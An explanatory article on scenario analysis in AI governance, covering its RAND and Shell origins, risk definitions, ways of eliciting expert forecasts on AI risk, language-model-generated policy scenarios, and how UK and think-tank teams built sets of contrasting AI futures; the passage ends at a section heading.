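# Scenario analysis and what-if stories in AI governance and contingency planning

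## What scenario analysis is and what it adds to a risk estimate

Scenario analysis is a method of planning for an uncertain future. Planners describe several ways events could unfold, or one in detail, and then ask how their plans would fare. Military analysts and oil companies used it decades before anyone applied it to AI. Governments, research groups and AI developers now use it for AI because many of the harms that worry them have never happened, so nobody can estimate their probability from past cases.

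A scenario is a coherent account of how the future could unfold that explains how each event leads to the next. Its author claims only that the account is consistent and possible, and may well think another course of events is more likely. A prediction is the stronger claim that something will happen. A probability estimate is a number for how likely an event is, such as 5% for a major AI-assisted attack on a power grid before 2030, and it need not include an explanation of how the event would come about.

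Predictions, probability estimates and scenarios also fail in different ways. A prediction fails if the event does not occur. One outcome can almost never prove a probability estimate wrong, so a reviewer has to collect many estimates from the same forecaster and check whether the events rated at 5% happened about one time in twenty. A scenario fails if one of its steps could not happen or if two of its parts contradict each other. It does not fail just because its exact events never happen, since every added detail makes the whole story less probable.

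### Four kinds of scenario

Writers on AI use the word "scenario" for at least four things. A scenario set is a group of contrasting scenarios built together so that planners can make a plan that works in each. This is the standard form in business. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes planners developing a small number of plausible futures and asking how each would affect the organisation. The UK Government Office for Science published such a set for AI in 2030. A forecast story is one detailed, dated scenario that its writers consider close to their best guess, such as the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*. A prescriptive scenario, such as *AI 2040: Plan A*, shows a recommended policy being carried out and its results. A harm scenario traces the steps from one hazard to one loss. *Risk assessment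 at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) suggests that developers start from worst cases, such as the leak of a model, and work out the harm that would follow.

| Kind | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario set | Would our plan hold up if things went quite differently from what we expect? | UK Government Office for Science scenarios for AI in 2030 |
| Forecast story | What do the authors think will happen, and when? | *AI 2027* |
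| Prescriptive scenario | What would carrying out this policy involve, and where would it lead? | *AI 2040: Plan A* |
| Harm scenario | By what steps could this hazard produce this loss? | A leaked model, in Koessler and Schuett |

The labels matter because a fair criticism of one kind of scenario can be irrelevant to another. Calling a forecast story unlikely is a serious criticism, but it is a weak one of a single scenario in a set. A harm scenario can be very unlikely and still justify spending if the loss is large enough. For a prescriptive scenario, the natural question is whether anybody would adopt the policy.

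### From RAND to Shell

Herman Kahn, a defence analyst at the RAND Corporation, wrote brief stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. Leo Rosten, a screenwriter he knew, suggested calling them "scenarios". strategy+business' *The man who saw the future* dates the first of these stories to the late 1940s, while Chermack and colleagues put RAND's use of scenario planning in the 1950s. Kahn left RAND in 1961 and co-founded the Hudson Institute, which sold the approach to corporations. Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios* describes the scenario as a way to stimulate and discipline the imagination, "not used as a predictive device", and argues that critics who find a scenario unrealistic should attack that scenario rather than the method. Gaston Berger and Bertrand de Jouvenel developed a similar approach in France at about the same time. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson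 and Kupers, 2013) reports that the Americans came to assign likelihoods to their outcomes, whereas the French cared more about what ought to happen.

Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, planners at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, learned from Kahn but asked only that a scenario be plausible. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, recounts that the team's first set, in 1971, offered four consistent futures with figures, but managers could do nothing with them. The team then studied the oil exporters one by one and found that none had both ample reserves and a good use for the income from pumping them faster. They concluded that supply would tighten, though the date was uncertain. The 1972 scenarios put the squeeze in 1975, and the embargo came in October 1973. Wack says that the 1973 scenarios changed how managers saw their world, but that in the months after the 1972 presentations no more than a third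 of Shell's critical decision centres acted on them. How much Shell gained is disputed. The strategy+business article credits the scenarios with helping Shell prosper more than its rivals. Wilkinson, a former Shell scenario planner, and Kupers, a former Shell executive, interviewed almost every surviving veteran and report "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating events better than other companies. Turnbull (2022), in *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'*, cites the historian Bretton Fosbrook's doubt that the scenarios affected Shell's operational strategy, and attributes part of Wack's fame to later publicity by Art Kleiner, who wrote the strategy+business article, and others. Turnbull nonetheless finds evidence in Wack's papers that the work influenced the company, and adds that other oil companies were also warning governments of shortages.

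### Where the scenario sits in a risk estimate

Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick (1981), in *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave a definition that risk analysts still use. To state a risk, on their account, is to answer three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what would the consequences be? Each answer to the first question is a scenario, *s*. It has a likelihood, *p*, and a consequence, *x*, and the risk is the complete list of such triplets:

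R = {⟨s₁, p₁, x₁⟩, ⟨s₂, p₂, x₂⟩, …, ⟨s_N, p_N, x_N⟩}

Any risk estimate depends on a scenario, even if no one has written it down. An analyst who gives a probability for "an AI catastrophe" has some list of events in mind, and a colleague with a different list is estimating the probability of something else.

Kaplan and Garrick objected to reducing the list of scenarios to one figure by multiplying likelihood by consequence. A 10% chance of losing £1 million and a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing £10 billion both come to an expected loss of £100,000, but no finance minister would treat them alike. Kaplan and Garrick instead summarise a risk as a curve that shows the chance of losing at least a given amount. To draw it, the analyst sorts the scenarios by severity and, for each level of loss, adds up the probabilities of all the scenarios at least that bad.

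They also saw that no list of scenarios is complete, so they added an entry, with its own probability, for everything the analyst has not thought of. The probabilities then account for unlisted scenarios, but the analyst has to pick a probability for an entry with no description.

### When the probabilities are missing

The amount of evidence behind *p* varies enormously. A bank that has logged a million answers from its customer-service chatbot can count the wrong ones and estimate next month's error rate quite well. Nobody can do that for the chance that a criminal group steals a leading AI model and uses it to shut down a port. The event is easy to describe, but there is no series of similar cases to count. The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), used "risk" for chances that can be measured and "uncertainty" for those that can't.

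Risk is harder to estimate when the possible outcomes are hard to list. If AI systems did most of a country's research for twenty years, for example, it would be difficult to say what could happen to its politics, let alone how likely each outcome was. Planners use the term "deep uncertainty" for situations where people cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the list of possible outcomes.

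Shell's managers were used to taking large gambles, as Wack points out. An exploratory well might cost $5 million or $50 million, and nobody knew what was down there until they drilled. But for drilling they had geological theory, comparisons with similar rock structures, and familiar ways of spreading the risk. They had no such tools for dealing with the uncertainty in the 1971 scenarios. Wack concluded that the uncertainty needed structure, which meant finding out what drove the oil market and which outcomes those forces ruled out.

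Many statisticians reject Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty, arguing that a person who has to bet will always settle on some odds. They are right that one can always produce a number, but it may not be very informative. If two well-informed advisers put the chance of the same event at 1% and 40%, the average of about 20% matches neither view. It also hides the likely reason for the gap, which is that they picture the event happening in different ways. Having each adviser write down their scenario at least shows where they disagree. Wilkinson and Kupers go further and criticize decision theory for assuming "that all outcomes can be known". That seems too strong, since a list of outcomes can legitimately include a catch-all entry for the unknown ones, like Kaplan and Garrick's, though there is very little basis for the probability assigned to it.

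### What a number leaves out

Two very different hazards can look identical in a risk register that records only chance and size. In one invented example, a national grid operator lets an AI system balance supply and demand, and on a January evening a faulty update makes it shut down a string of power stations within four minutes. In another, most of a country's hospitals come to rely on one AI system to decide which patients need an urgent scan. It overlooks a treatable group of cancers, and over four years the specialists who might have noticed retire or move to other work. If each hazard has a 1% chance of starting in any given year and would cause a total loss of £10 billion, the expected loss is £100 million a year for both.

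The two scenarios call for almost entirely different preparations. The grid operator would want to install updates in one region first, keep manual controls that work with the AI switched off, and rehearse the order in which stations restart. These measures have to be in place beforehand, because nobody will make a useful decision in those four minutes. The hospitals have four years, which is plenty of time to act if somebody is checking for problems. The obvious measures are a yearly audit, in which specialists re-examine a random sample of the system's decisions, and a rule that keeps enough of those specialists on staff.

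One can put a value on the audit. Suppose that the hospital loss builds up evenly at £2.5 billion a year, and that each yearly audit has a 60% chance of finding the fault, after which the losses stop. The first year's loss happens regardless. The second year's happens only if one audit has missed the fault (40%), the third's only if two have (16%), and the fourth's only if three have (6.4%):

2.5 + 1.0 + 0.4 + 0.16 = £4.06 billion

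The audit therefore saves about £5.9 billion if the fault occurs, or roughly £59 million a year on average at a 1% annual chance. A yearly audit of the grid's performance after the event would save nothing, because the whole loss falls on one evening. Both cases have the same risk estimate, a 1% annual chance of a £10 billion loss, but they differ in how the loss comes about and where someone could intervene to reduce it.

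Separate probabilities also don't show how causes interact. One of Shell's 1972 scenarios assumed that oil supply would keep up with demand. The company's exploration staff gave each oil province a 30% chance of holding the reserves this required, but every province had to succeed at once. If the provinces were independent, the chance of four all succeeding was less than 1%. Wack's planners called this the "three-miracles" scenario, and another of its miracles was that no accident would disrupt supply. Spare capacity had absorbed small crises in earlier years, but with every well already running at full capacity, even a minor war could cause a shortage. Similarly, in the hospital case, the fault does most of its damage because the specialists have gone.

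A risk estimate can also miss outcomes that nobody listed. In January 1971 Shell produced what it called a probabilistic approach to forecasting part of the cost of crude oil. Jefferson, who joined Shell as chief economist in 1974, reports in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022) that the company apparently could not conceive of an oil price above $2.75 a barrel by 1975. The strategy+business article puts the price that year at $13. However carefully the forecasters had assigned probabilities to prices below $2.75, their forecast did not cover the actual price.

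Scenarios did only somewhat better. According to Jefferson, the highest oil price in Shell's January 1973 set was $6.15, which is hard to reconcile with the strategy+business account of planners warning of $10 in 1972 and early 1973. But three of the scenarios did include a sudden change in the price and availability of oil before 1980. A manager who took them seriously would have prepared for the right sort of event but underestimated its size.

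### What a scenario cannot settle without a number

A ministry can't work out how much to spend on preparing for a scenario without an estimate of its probability. The hospital audit is worth up to £59 million a year if the fault has a 1% annual chance of arising, but about £600,000 if the chance is 1 in 10,000, and the story would be the same in both cases. Plausible stories are also easy to write, so a ministry that funded preparations for each one it received would end up rewarding the most prolific or the most vivid writers.

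The plausibility of a scenario doesn't show how much to stake on it, as Shell found with the growth of nuclear power. One of its 1971 scenarios had coal and nuclear power taking a much larger share of the world's energy. Jefferson says this work led to the costly purchase, in 1973, of half of Gulf General Atomics, which had a gas-cooled reactor design. By 1981 Shell had concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably at realistic prices, and Gulf bought out Shell's share. Chermack and colleagues summarise a similar complaint by Smit and Moraitis, who study corporate investment, that scenario planning tells rich stories about the future but often lacks the numerical detail to guide a bid or its timing.

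The objection is right about amounts, and Shell's own veterans largely accept it. Wilkinson and Kupers call quantification "essential to scenarios". They worry about whether the numbers or the scenarios come first, because a large model makes its users reluctant to question its assumptions. Shell's 2007 world energy model could not accommodate the 2008 financial crisis, the American shale-gas boom or Germany's faster turn to renewables after Fukushima. Yet the team had also used it to trace the effects of a deep recession, which made the scenarios it presented to Shell's executives within days of Lehman Brothers' collapse more credible.

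A decision may also need only a rough probability. If the hospital audit costs £5 million a year, it pays for itself whenever the annual chance of the fault exceeds about 1 in 1,200. Advisers who put that chance at 1% and 40% can therefore both vote to buy it. But they can work out the threshold only after someone has described how the loss builds up and where the audit would interrupt it.

### Its place among other techniques

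Koessler and Schuett searched risk management in finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, found more than 100 techniques, and picked ten that companies trying to build human-level AI could use to assess catastrophic risks. They sort the ten by the three steps of a standard risk assessment. The first step, identifying risks, includes scenario analysis, taxonomies of risk and the fishbone method. In the fishbone method, analysts start from an accident and repeatedly ask what could have caused it, whereas scenario analysis works forward from present conditions. The second step, analysing risks, includes the Delphi technique, a procedure for collecting experts' forecasts. The third, deciding which risks are acceptable, uses checklists and matrices of likelihood against consequence.

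In the version Koessler and Schuett describe, a company picks a few driving forces, such as the number of competing developers or relations between the United States and China, and combines them in every consistent way. It writes a story for each combination, searches each story for risks, and then plans responses. Koessler and Schuett favour qualitative techniques because AI catastrophes "have never happened before and most likely will not happen twice", but they think quantification "should at least be attempted". They also warn that all ten techniques together are not enough without direct tests of what AI models can do.

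They "recommend" scenario analysis, one grade below the "strongly recommended" they give to the Delphi technique, taxonomies and risk matrices. They find little evidence that scenarios written this way come true. They also note that the method includes no guidance on which driving forces to choose or how to combine them, so the result depends heavily on what the participants know.

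## Choosing experts and collecting their judgements

A scenario exercise can draw only on the part of its participants' knowledge that gets written down. Planners therefore have to decide early whom to invite, what to ask them, and whether they answer alone or in a group. The UK Government Office for Science used a panel of over 70 experts for its 2030 scenarios, though a city council would probably have to work with eight.

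### What planners ask for

Suppose a transport ministry wants scenarios about criminals using AI to shut down a port. It first asks experts which factors matter. A machine-learning researcher may name how well AI models find software flaws, while a harbour engineer may point out that one supplier's software controls most of the country's container terminals. The ministry then asks how much each factor could change by 2030. For example, a terminal might be able to work on paper for two days or for a week.

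The next step is to rule out combinations that make little sense. For example, if anyone can download a model as capable as the best closed one, there is little reason to write a scenario in which the criminals must steal the closed one to succeed. The ministry then asks what would follow from the remaining combinations, such as which goods would run short if the largest port closed for ten days.

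Experts can answer questions about consequences with conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event assuming another has happened. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, used these in a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods. They surveyed eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. They asked how much AI progress would speed up under several hypothetical conditions, and how that would affect society.

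Experts' views on individual factors can also determine which scenarios get written. Convergence Analysis, a research group working on AI strategy, describes a study in which Kilian and colleagues listed 14 factors with a total of 47 possible values, which gave 15,116,544 combinations. They surveyed experts on each factor and used a computational method to find four scenarios that matched clusters of the answers. Convergence Analysis points out that the four scenarios are only as predictive as the experts' forecasts.

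### Whom to invite

Machine-learning researchers can say what AI models may soon be able to do, but most of the port scenario happens outside the model. A security engineer knows how attackers get into control systems. The night-shift manager at the terminal knows whether anyone there can still move containers with the computers off. The ministry also needs an economist to trace the shortages, a lawyer who can say whether the minister may order ships to another harbour, and a police officer who has seen what ransomware gangs do once they are inside a network.

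In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report on what they believe is the largest survey of AI researchers, with 2,778 respondents in October 2023. They caution that these researchers may lack general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect how AI develops. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI might become smarter than humans.

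The ministry should also look for people who disagree with each other. If everyone on a panel comes from the same laboratory or professional network, they will probably leave out the same things.

### The Delphi method, step by step

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to collect a group's judgement without the usual effects of a meeting, where people defer to rank or to whoever speaks first. Experts answer separately, read one another's reasons without names attached, and answer again. In the original form they never meet, but many later versions add a discussion between the rounds. With invented numbers, the port exercise might go like this:

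1. Each expert answers alone and writes down reasons. The ministry asks twelve people for the chance that criminals using AI will stop a major port for at least three days before 2030. The answers run from 1% to 40%, with a median of 4.5%. Nobody has heard the professor's number yet, so nobody can lean towards it.
2. The facilitator sends round all the answers and reasons without names. The two highest answers come with the same argument, that most terminals share a software supplier and one flaw would expose them all. Several of the low ones cite an earlier outage, when staff went back to paper and were unloading ships within a day.
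3. The group discusses the reasons. It turns out that four people counted a port working at half speed as "stopped" and eight did not, so the facilitator fixes a definition: no containers leave.
4. Everyone answers again in private and explains any change. The twelve answers are now 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 8, 8, 10, 12, 25 and 35%.
5. The ministry publishes the median, 7%, together with the spread. The middle six answers run from 5% to 10% and the extremes are 2% and 35%. It prints the best argument for each extreme beside them.

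A reader who saw only the 7% would not learn that two participants think one supplier puts every terminal at risk, a claim the ministry could check with a few phone calls.

Answers often move closer together in the second round, but that alone doesn't mean they have moved closer to the truth. An expert who goes from 40% to 10% and writes that she hadn't known about the paper system has learned something, but one who makes the same change without explanation may just dislike standing out.

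### Workshops, Delphi rounds and surveys

The three common ways of consulting experts differ mostly in how much they let participants affect one another.

| Method | Cost | Risk that loud voices dominate | What planners have at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open workshop | A day or two of everyone's time | High, unless the facilitator collects written answers first | New ideas and links between them; dissent only if someone noted it |
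| Delphi rounds | Weeks or months, a skilled facilitator, and some dropouts | Low in the private rounds, higher in any open discussion | Each person's estimates, reasons and changes of mind |
| Survey | Minutes per respondent, but much work in recruiting and in testing questions | None between respondents, though the wording can steer all of them | Comparable answers from many people, with few reasons |

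A workshop is useful early on for identifying which factors matter, because one participant's remark can remind another of something nobody had listed. Estimates are better collected in private, as in a Delphi exercise, but this takes a lot of effort when the subject is hard. One participant in a large FRI tournament recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning.

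Surveys avoid the delay but have their own faults. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) lists several: respondents agree with a statement whatever they think, give the first acceptable answer, or react to the order of the questions. Researchers can also report the answers as if they had asked a different question. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* objects that FRI asked panelists what share of the panel would choose each of several AI scenarios, then reported the answers as the scenarios' probabilities. A panelist who is barely confident that 30% will choose the slow scenario and one who is nearly certain of it both write 30%. In a workshop, a participant would probably have asked for the question to be clarified.

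### How much the wording changes the answer

Grace and colleagues tested their survey by asking random groups the same question in different words. The question was when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some respondents gave the number of years until the chance reached 50%, and their combined answer was 17 years. Others gave the chance of it happening within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 or 50 years, and their combined answer put the 50% point 34 years away.

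The gap grew when the survey asked about occupations instead of tasks. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that they could do every occupation only by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the dates ought to be close. Some of the difference may come from the surrounding text. The occupation group first had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons and others could be automated, and only the task group was told to assume that science continued without major disruption. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap.

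Answers about extinction varied less. In 2023 the researchers used three wordings, and the median was 5% or 10% each time. When the question was about AI advances causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, 47% of respondents put the chance above 10%. When it was about human inability to control AI causing the same outcome, 51% did, although this should be no more likely, since losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause it. The four-point difference could be chance with samples of this size. Members of the public are far more sensitive to how a question is asked. In a separate study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower when the question included example odds of rare events.

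The forecasts are also unstable over time. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for machines doing every task moved 13 years closer, after moving only one year in the previous six. ChatGPT had recently launched, so it was reasonable for respondents to change their views, but a ministry that had planned around the 2022 date would have needed a new plan within about fourteen months.

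### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the most ambitious attempt to improve on surveys. It brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters to estimate risks from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. Participants first forecast alone, then exchanged written arguments in teams and revised their numbers. Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for decades, so the organisers paid bonuses for persuasive arguments and for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts, as FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* explains.

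Grace and colleagues report that the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. The 95% intervals for these medians are 0.49% to 10% for experts and 0.10% to 0.75% for superforecasters, so the true ratio could be much smaller or much larger than eight.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find that after months of argument neither side had materially changed the other's views. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they won't soon be proved wrong. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

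There are more ordinary explanations. According to readers of FRI's announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and several participants found comment threads a poor place to argue. The experts were also not a random sample. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement.

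The format can't be the whole explanation, because a later project had much the same outcome. FRI's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a structured exchange between people concerned about AI and sceptics. Neither side changed its views much, and their forecasts of existential catastrophe stayed roughly 20 percentage points apart. The participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change somebody's mind, but one of the best short-term cruxes they found was expected to narrow the gap by only about one point. The two groups' forecasts were closer for a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, with medians of 40% and 30%.

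### What the results so far show

When FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* appeared, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. AI had progressed faster than either the experts or the superforecasters expected. Experts had given an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%, to the results that AI achieved on three benchmarks (standard sets of test questions for AI models) and the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome that experts had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%.

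Experts did better on the AI questions, but superforecasters were more accurate on the climate questions. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts were also further off on the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air. In both fields they expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. Four AI questions are too few to show how much of the experts' advantage on them came from knowing the subject.

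Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or predicting that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, a large gain but not enough to beat the trend rule. FRI also found no significant correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk, so the results so far give planners little reason to trust one group's extinction estimates over the other's.

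More recent comparisons suggest the same about AI. FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel puts new questions every month to AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and skilled forecasters. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (2026) concludes that recent benchmark performance suggests the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a survey from April and May 2026, in which both groups expected AI to have a greater impact than they had nine months earlier. However, benchmarks measure only how a model performs on tests. An expert who underestimates progress on them can still be right about when AI will affect ports or hospitals, or even expect those effects too early.

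### Dates, mechanisms and disagreements

Scenario writers should ask AI experts how events could happen and where the experts disagree, and give less weight to the dates they predict. The evidence against relying on those dates is strong, because rewording a question can double the predicted time to an event and forecasting errors on AI benchmarks have mostly been in one direction.

Much less evidence supports the claim that experts are good at explaining mechanisms. The tournament scored probabilities and did not test whether the experts' explanations of events were right. The adversarial collaboration also gives some reason for doubt, because finding a crux did little to settle the argument.

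Still, a mechanism can be useful to a planner even if its author can't say when it will happen. The ministry can check the claim about the shared software supplier this month, whatever the chance of an attack by 2030. Planners can also turn an unresolved disagreement into two scenarios, where a compromise estimate would have given them one. The ministry can then test its plan against both views of the pace of AI without deciding which is right.

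Forecast dates are still useful. The tournament's experts did better than superforecasters on AI and far better than the public overall, and Grace and colleagues reasonably argue that familiarity with the technology makes AI researchers well placed to guess. A careful planner would ask the question in two ways, use the median of many answers, and compare it with a simple trend line. If the answers are 17 and 34 years, the plan should work for both, and also for an earlier date, because AI progress has lately come sooner than experts predicted.

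### Scenarios written by laypeople

Experts tend to describe the harms they study. People who use a system every day, or lose work to it, may notice others. *Simulating Policy Impacts* (Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2024) also cites research that finds experts prone to wishful thinking about what a technology will be able to do.

Laypeople need some help to get started. *Particip-AI* (2024) describes a survey that asks lay users to imagine uses for two invented technologies, one like current generative AI and one five to ten years more advanced, with expert-level knowledge. For each use, they consider the harms of failure and of deliberate misuse. They then consider what people would lose if nobody developed that use, a question that is easy to leave out of an exercise about risk.

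Written stories can also produce a usable list of harms. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger asked a diverse group of people to write scenarios about generative AI and the news, then sorted the impacts they described into 50 types under ten themes, such as labour, security and well-being. The list shows what harms people can imagine and worry about, but not how often those harms will occur.

### Scenarios written and rated by language models

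Barnett and colleagues used that list to test whether a language model could write the scenarios instead. When they gave GPT-4 only the ten broad themes, its stories covered a narrow range. Of its ten stories about well-being, nine covered mental harm and none covered physical harm. Coverage was much better when they prompted it with each of the 50 specific impacts, so the breadth came from the laypeople's stories.

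For each impact, GPT-4 wrote three short stories set in the United States in 2029. It then rewrote each one as if Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which requires transparency about AI-generated content, were in force. The researchers discarded 33 of the 150 pairs after checking whether they represented the intended impacts, and 234 people rated the rest for severity, plausibility, the number of people affected and the effect on vulnerable groups. The raters thought the law would reduce harms to labour and well-being but do little about harms to social cohesion and security. Because GPT-4 wrote both versions, these ratings depend on how it portrayed the law's effects. They can show where a policy may be weak, but they can't replace evidence from a country that has tried it.

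A follow-up goes further. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, use a model to do the rating as well, after aligning it with scores from laypeople. The study covers political manipulation, unemployment and media sensationalism. Laypeople proposed the remedies, and for political manipulation alone there were 31, which makes more than two billion possible packages. A search program called a genetic algorithm tries many packages, keeps and recombines the better ones, and scores each by a formula:

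F = αM − βC + γD

Here M is the model's estimate of how much severity and reach drop between the original story and the rewritten one, C is the cost, and D is how strongly laypeople favour the measures. The policymaker chooses the weights α, β and γ. Laypeople gave high scores to news publishers disclosing their use of AI (19.7 out of 21) and to schools teaching digital literacy (18.0), but the cost panel rated the first at 1 on a three-point scale and the second at 3. With equal weights, the program selected only a few cheap and popular measures, whereas a heavy weight on reducing harm produced a long and varied list.

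The study's authors served as the cost panel and agreed only moderately with one another (a kappa of 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement by chance). The study stresses that M measures perceived harm. It also notes that language models reproduce average opinions better than those of particular groups, especially marginalised ones, who are often the people whose experience the experts lacked.

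Models may help more as assistants. *From Prediction to Foresight* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) cites research in which models improved human forecasting accuracy by 23%, along with more cautious findings, and argues that they should support policymakers' judgement without replacing it. In a Delphi exercise, the best time to introduce a model is probably after participants have privately given their first answers, when it can suggest more factors without anchoring those initial estimates.

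## Building a set of contrasting futures

Once experts have listed the factors that matter, planners usually have far more possible futures than anyone could use. Ten factors with two possible values each make 1,024 combinations. Planners can narrow these down with morphological analysis. They list the possible values of each factor, remove the combinations whose values contradict each other, and write up a few of the rest as scenarios.

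The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) explains the steps for building scenarios clearly enough for another team to follow. The Office, which advises UK ministers, built these first scenarios in 2023 to inform that November's AI Safety Summit. It published them in April 2025 and a new set in June 2026.

### The decision and the horizon

The purpose of the scenarios determines which uncertainties matter. A transport ministry deciding whether container terminals must keep a paper backup needs to know how quickly AI is getting better at finding software flaws, but it can ignore whether people form romantic attachments to chatbots. The decision also determines how far ahead the scenarios should extend. If the backup takes three years to install and should last another ten, scenarios that end next year won't help the ministry decide.

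The UK team wanted scenarios for every department, so it asked broadly how AI might affect the UK by 2030. It left new UK policies out of the scenarios because a department can't test a policy against a future in which the government has already adopted it. Because the question was so broad, each department has to work out what the scenarios imply for its own field. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes work by the Department of Health and Social Care, which took highly capable AI as given and varied how the health service might deploy and govern it.

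### From factors to axes

A critical uncertainty has to be both important and unknown. In 2023 the Government Office for Science was confident that the leading models would keep improving for a few years, so every scenario assumed they would. It did not know how far they would improve by 2030, so it treated that as a critical uncertainty. Through workshops and desk research, the team identified 27 narrower uncertainties and grouped them into five: what AI can do, who controls and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate.

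Grouping factors into axes keeps their number manageable, but it links factors that could vary independently. The team put open-source models, low computing needs and a plentiful supply of chips at the same end of one axis, though a company could easily release an open model that only a large data centre can run. In the 2026 update, the Office moved computing and chip constraints to the capability axis.

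The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, had a more explicit rule for choosing. It began with 25 factors that could change a major decision about AI and kept nine, preferring those in the middle of a causal chain. It dropped a Chinese blockade of Taiwan because the blockade would matter mainly through its effects on chip supplies and the US–China race. It dropped job losses because they would largely follow from how autonomous AI systems became. The rule keeps planners from counting the same uncertainty twice, although a labour ministry would want to include job losses.

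Each uncertainty then becomes an axis whose ends are far apart but both believable. The low end of the UK's 2023 capability axis is AI that only responds to requests, with a human overseeing it. The high end is an early form of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that sets its own goals and improves itself. AGI means AI that performs at least as well as people on most mental tasks. The UK team admitted that two values per axis were unrealistic, and brought back the intermediate values when it wrote the stories.

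The Centre also used two values, but it defined them by thresholds. For example, there is a "clear front-runner" if one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors. Planners can agree on whether that has happened much more easily than on whether AI has become "more safe", one end of a UK axis.

### Removing the combinations that can't hold together

Five axes with two ends each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Checking the axes two at a time is easier than judging 32 whole worlds. Five axes form 10 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of ends, so the team has 40 judgements to make.

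Call the axes A to E and their ends 1 and 2. Suppose A1 and B1 can't occur together. The other three axes can still take either value, so this one judgement removes 2³ = 8 of the 32 combinations. Now suppose A1 and C1 can't occur together either. That also rules out eight, but four of them contain B1 and have already gone, so the total removed is:

8 + 8 − 4 = 12

Twenty combinations remain after two judgements, and the UK team's checks left 13. Four forbidden pairs would be enough to leave only 13 if they formed a chain (A1 with B1, B1 with C1, C1 with D1, and D1 with E1). So a few of the 40 judgements can decide most of the outcome, and one mistaken judgement can remove a quarter of all futures before anyone writes about them. Planners should therefore publish the combinations they forbid, with their reasons.

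The Centre for Future Generations did this, so readers can dispute its choices. It ruled out a US–China arms race in a world where AI can't greatly speed up AI research, reasoning that governments wouldn't then treat AI as a national security priority. That is doubtful, because governments can race towards something they only expect. It also ruled out having a clear front-runner while the US leads China by less than a year, unless there is an international agreement. These two conditions contradict each other if the front-runner is American, but a Chinese developer a year ahead of everyone would satisfy both. This exclusion therefore depends on the assumption that the US is in front.

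The Centre also left out futures in which anyone can download powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows. It considered them plausible, but thought misuse more relevant to policy and wanted to limit the number of scenarios. A minister who used the set to decide whether to restrict open models would see only futures in which these models cause harm.

The Centre's last exclusion covers worlds with neither automated AI research nor a reliable way to make advanced AI share its developers' goals, because it thought the second problem less pressing without the first. Nine yes-or-no factors make 512 combinations. The two exclusions that involve automated research leave five-eighths of them, the one about front-runners leaves seven-eighths, and the one about open models leaves three-quarters:

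512 × 5/8 × 7/8 × 3/4 = 210

The team then grouped the remaining futures into about ten stories. Most of the reduction from 210 to ten came from the team's judgment about which futures were similar.

These checks can't catch a contradiction involving a factor that has no axis. One of the UK's 2023 scenarios, AI Disrupts the Workforce, had only a middling score for AI use. In 2026 the Government Office for Science gave the scenario's successor the maximum score, reasoning that many firms would have to adopt AI before job losses became widespread. The 2023 team had no axis for job losses, so comparing its axes in pairs wouldn't have exposed the problem.

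### Choosing a few and writing them up

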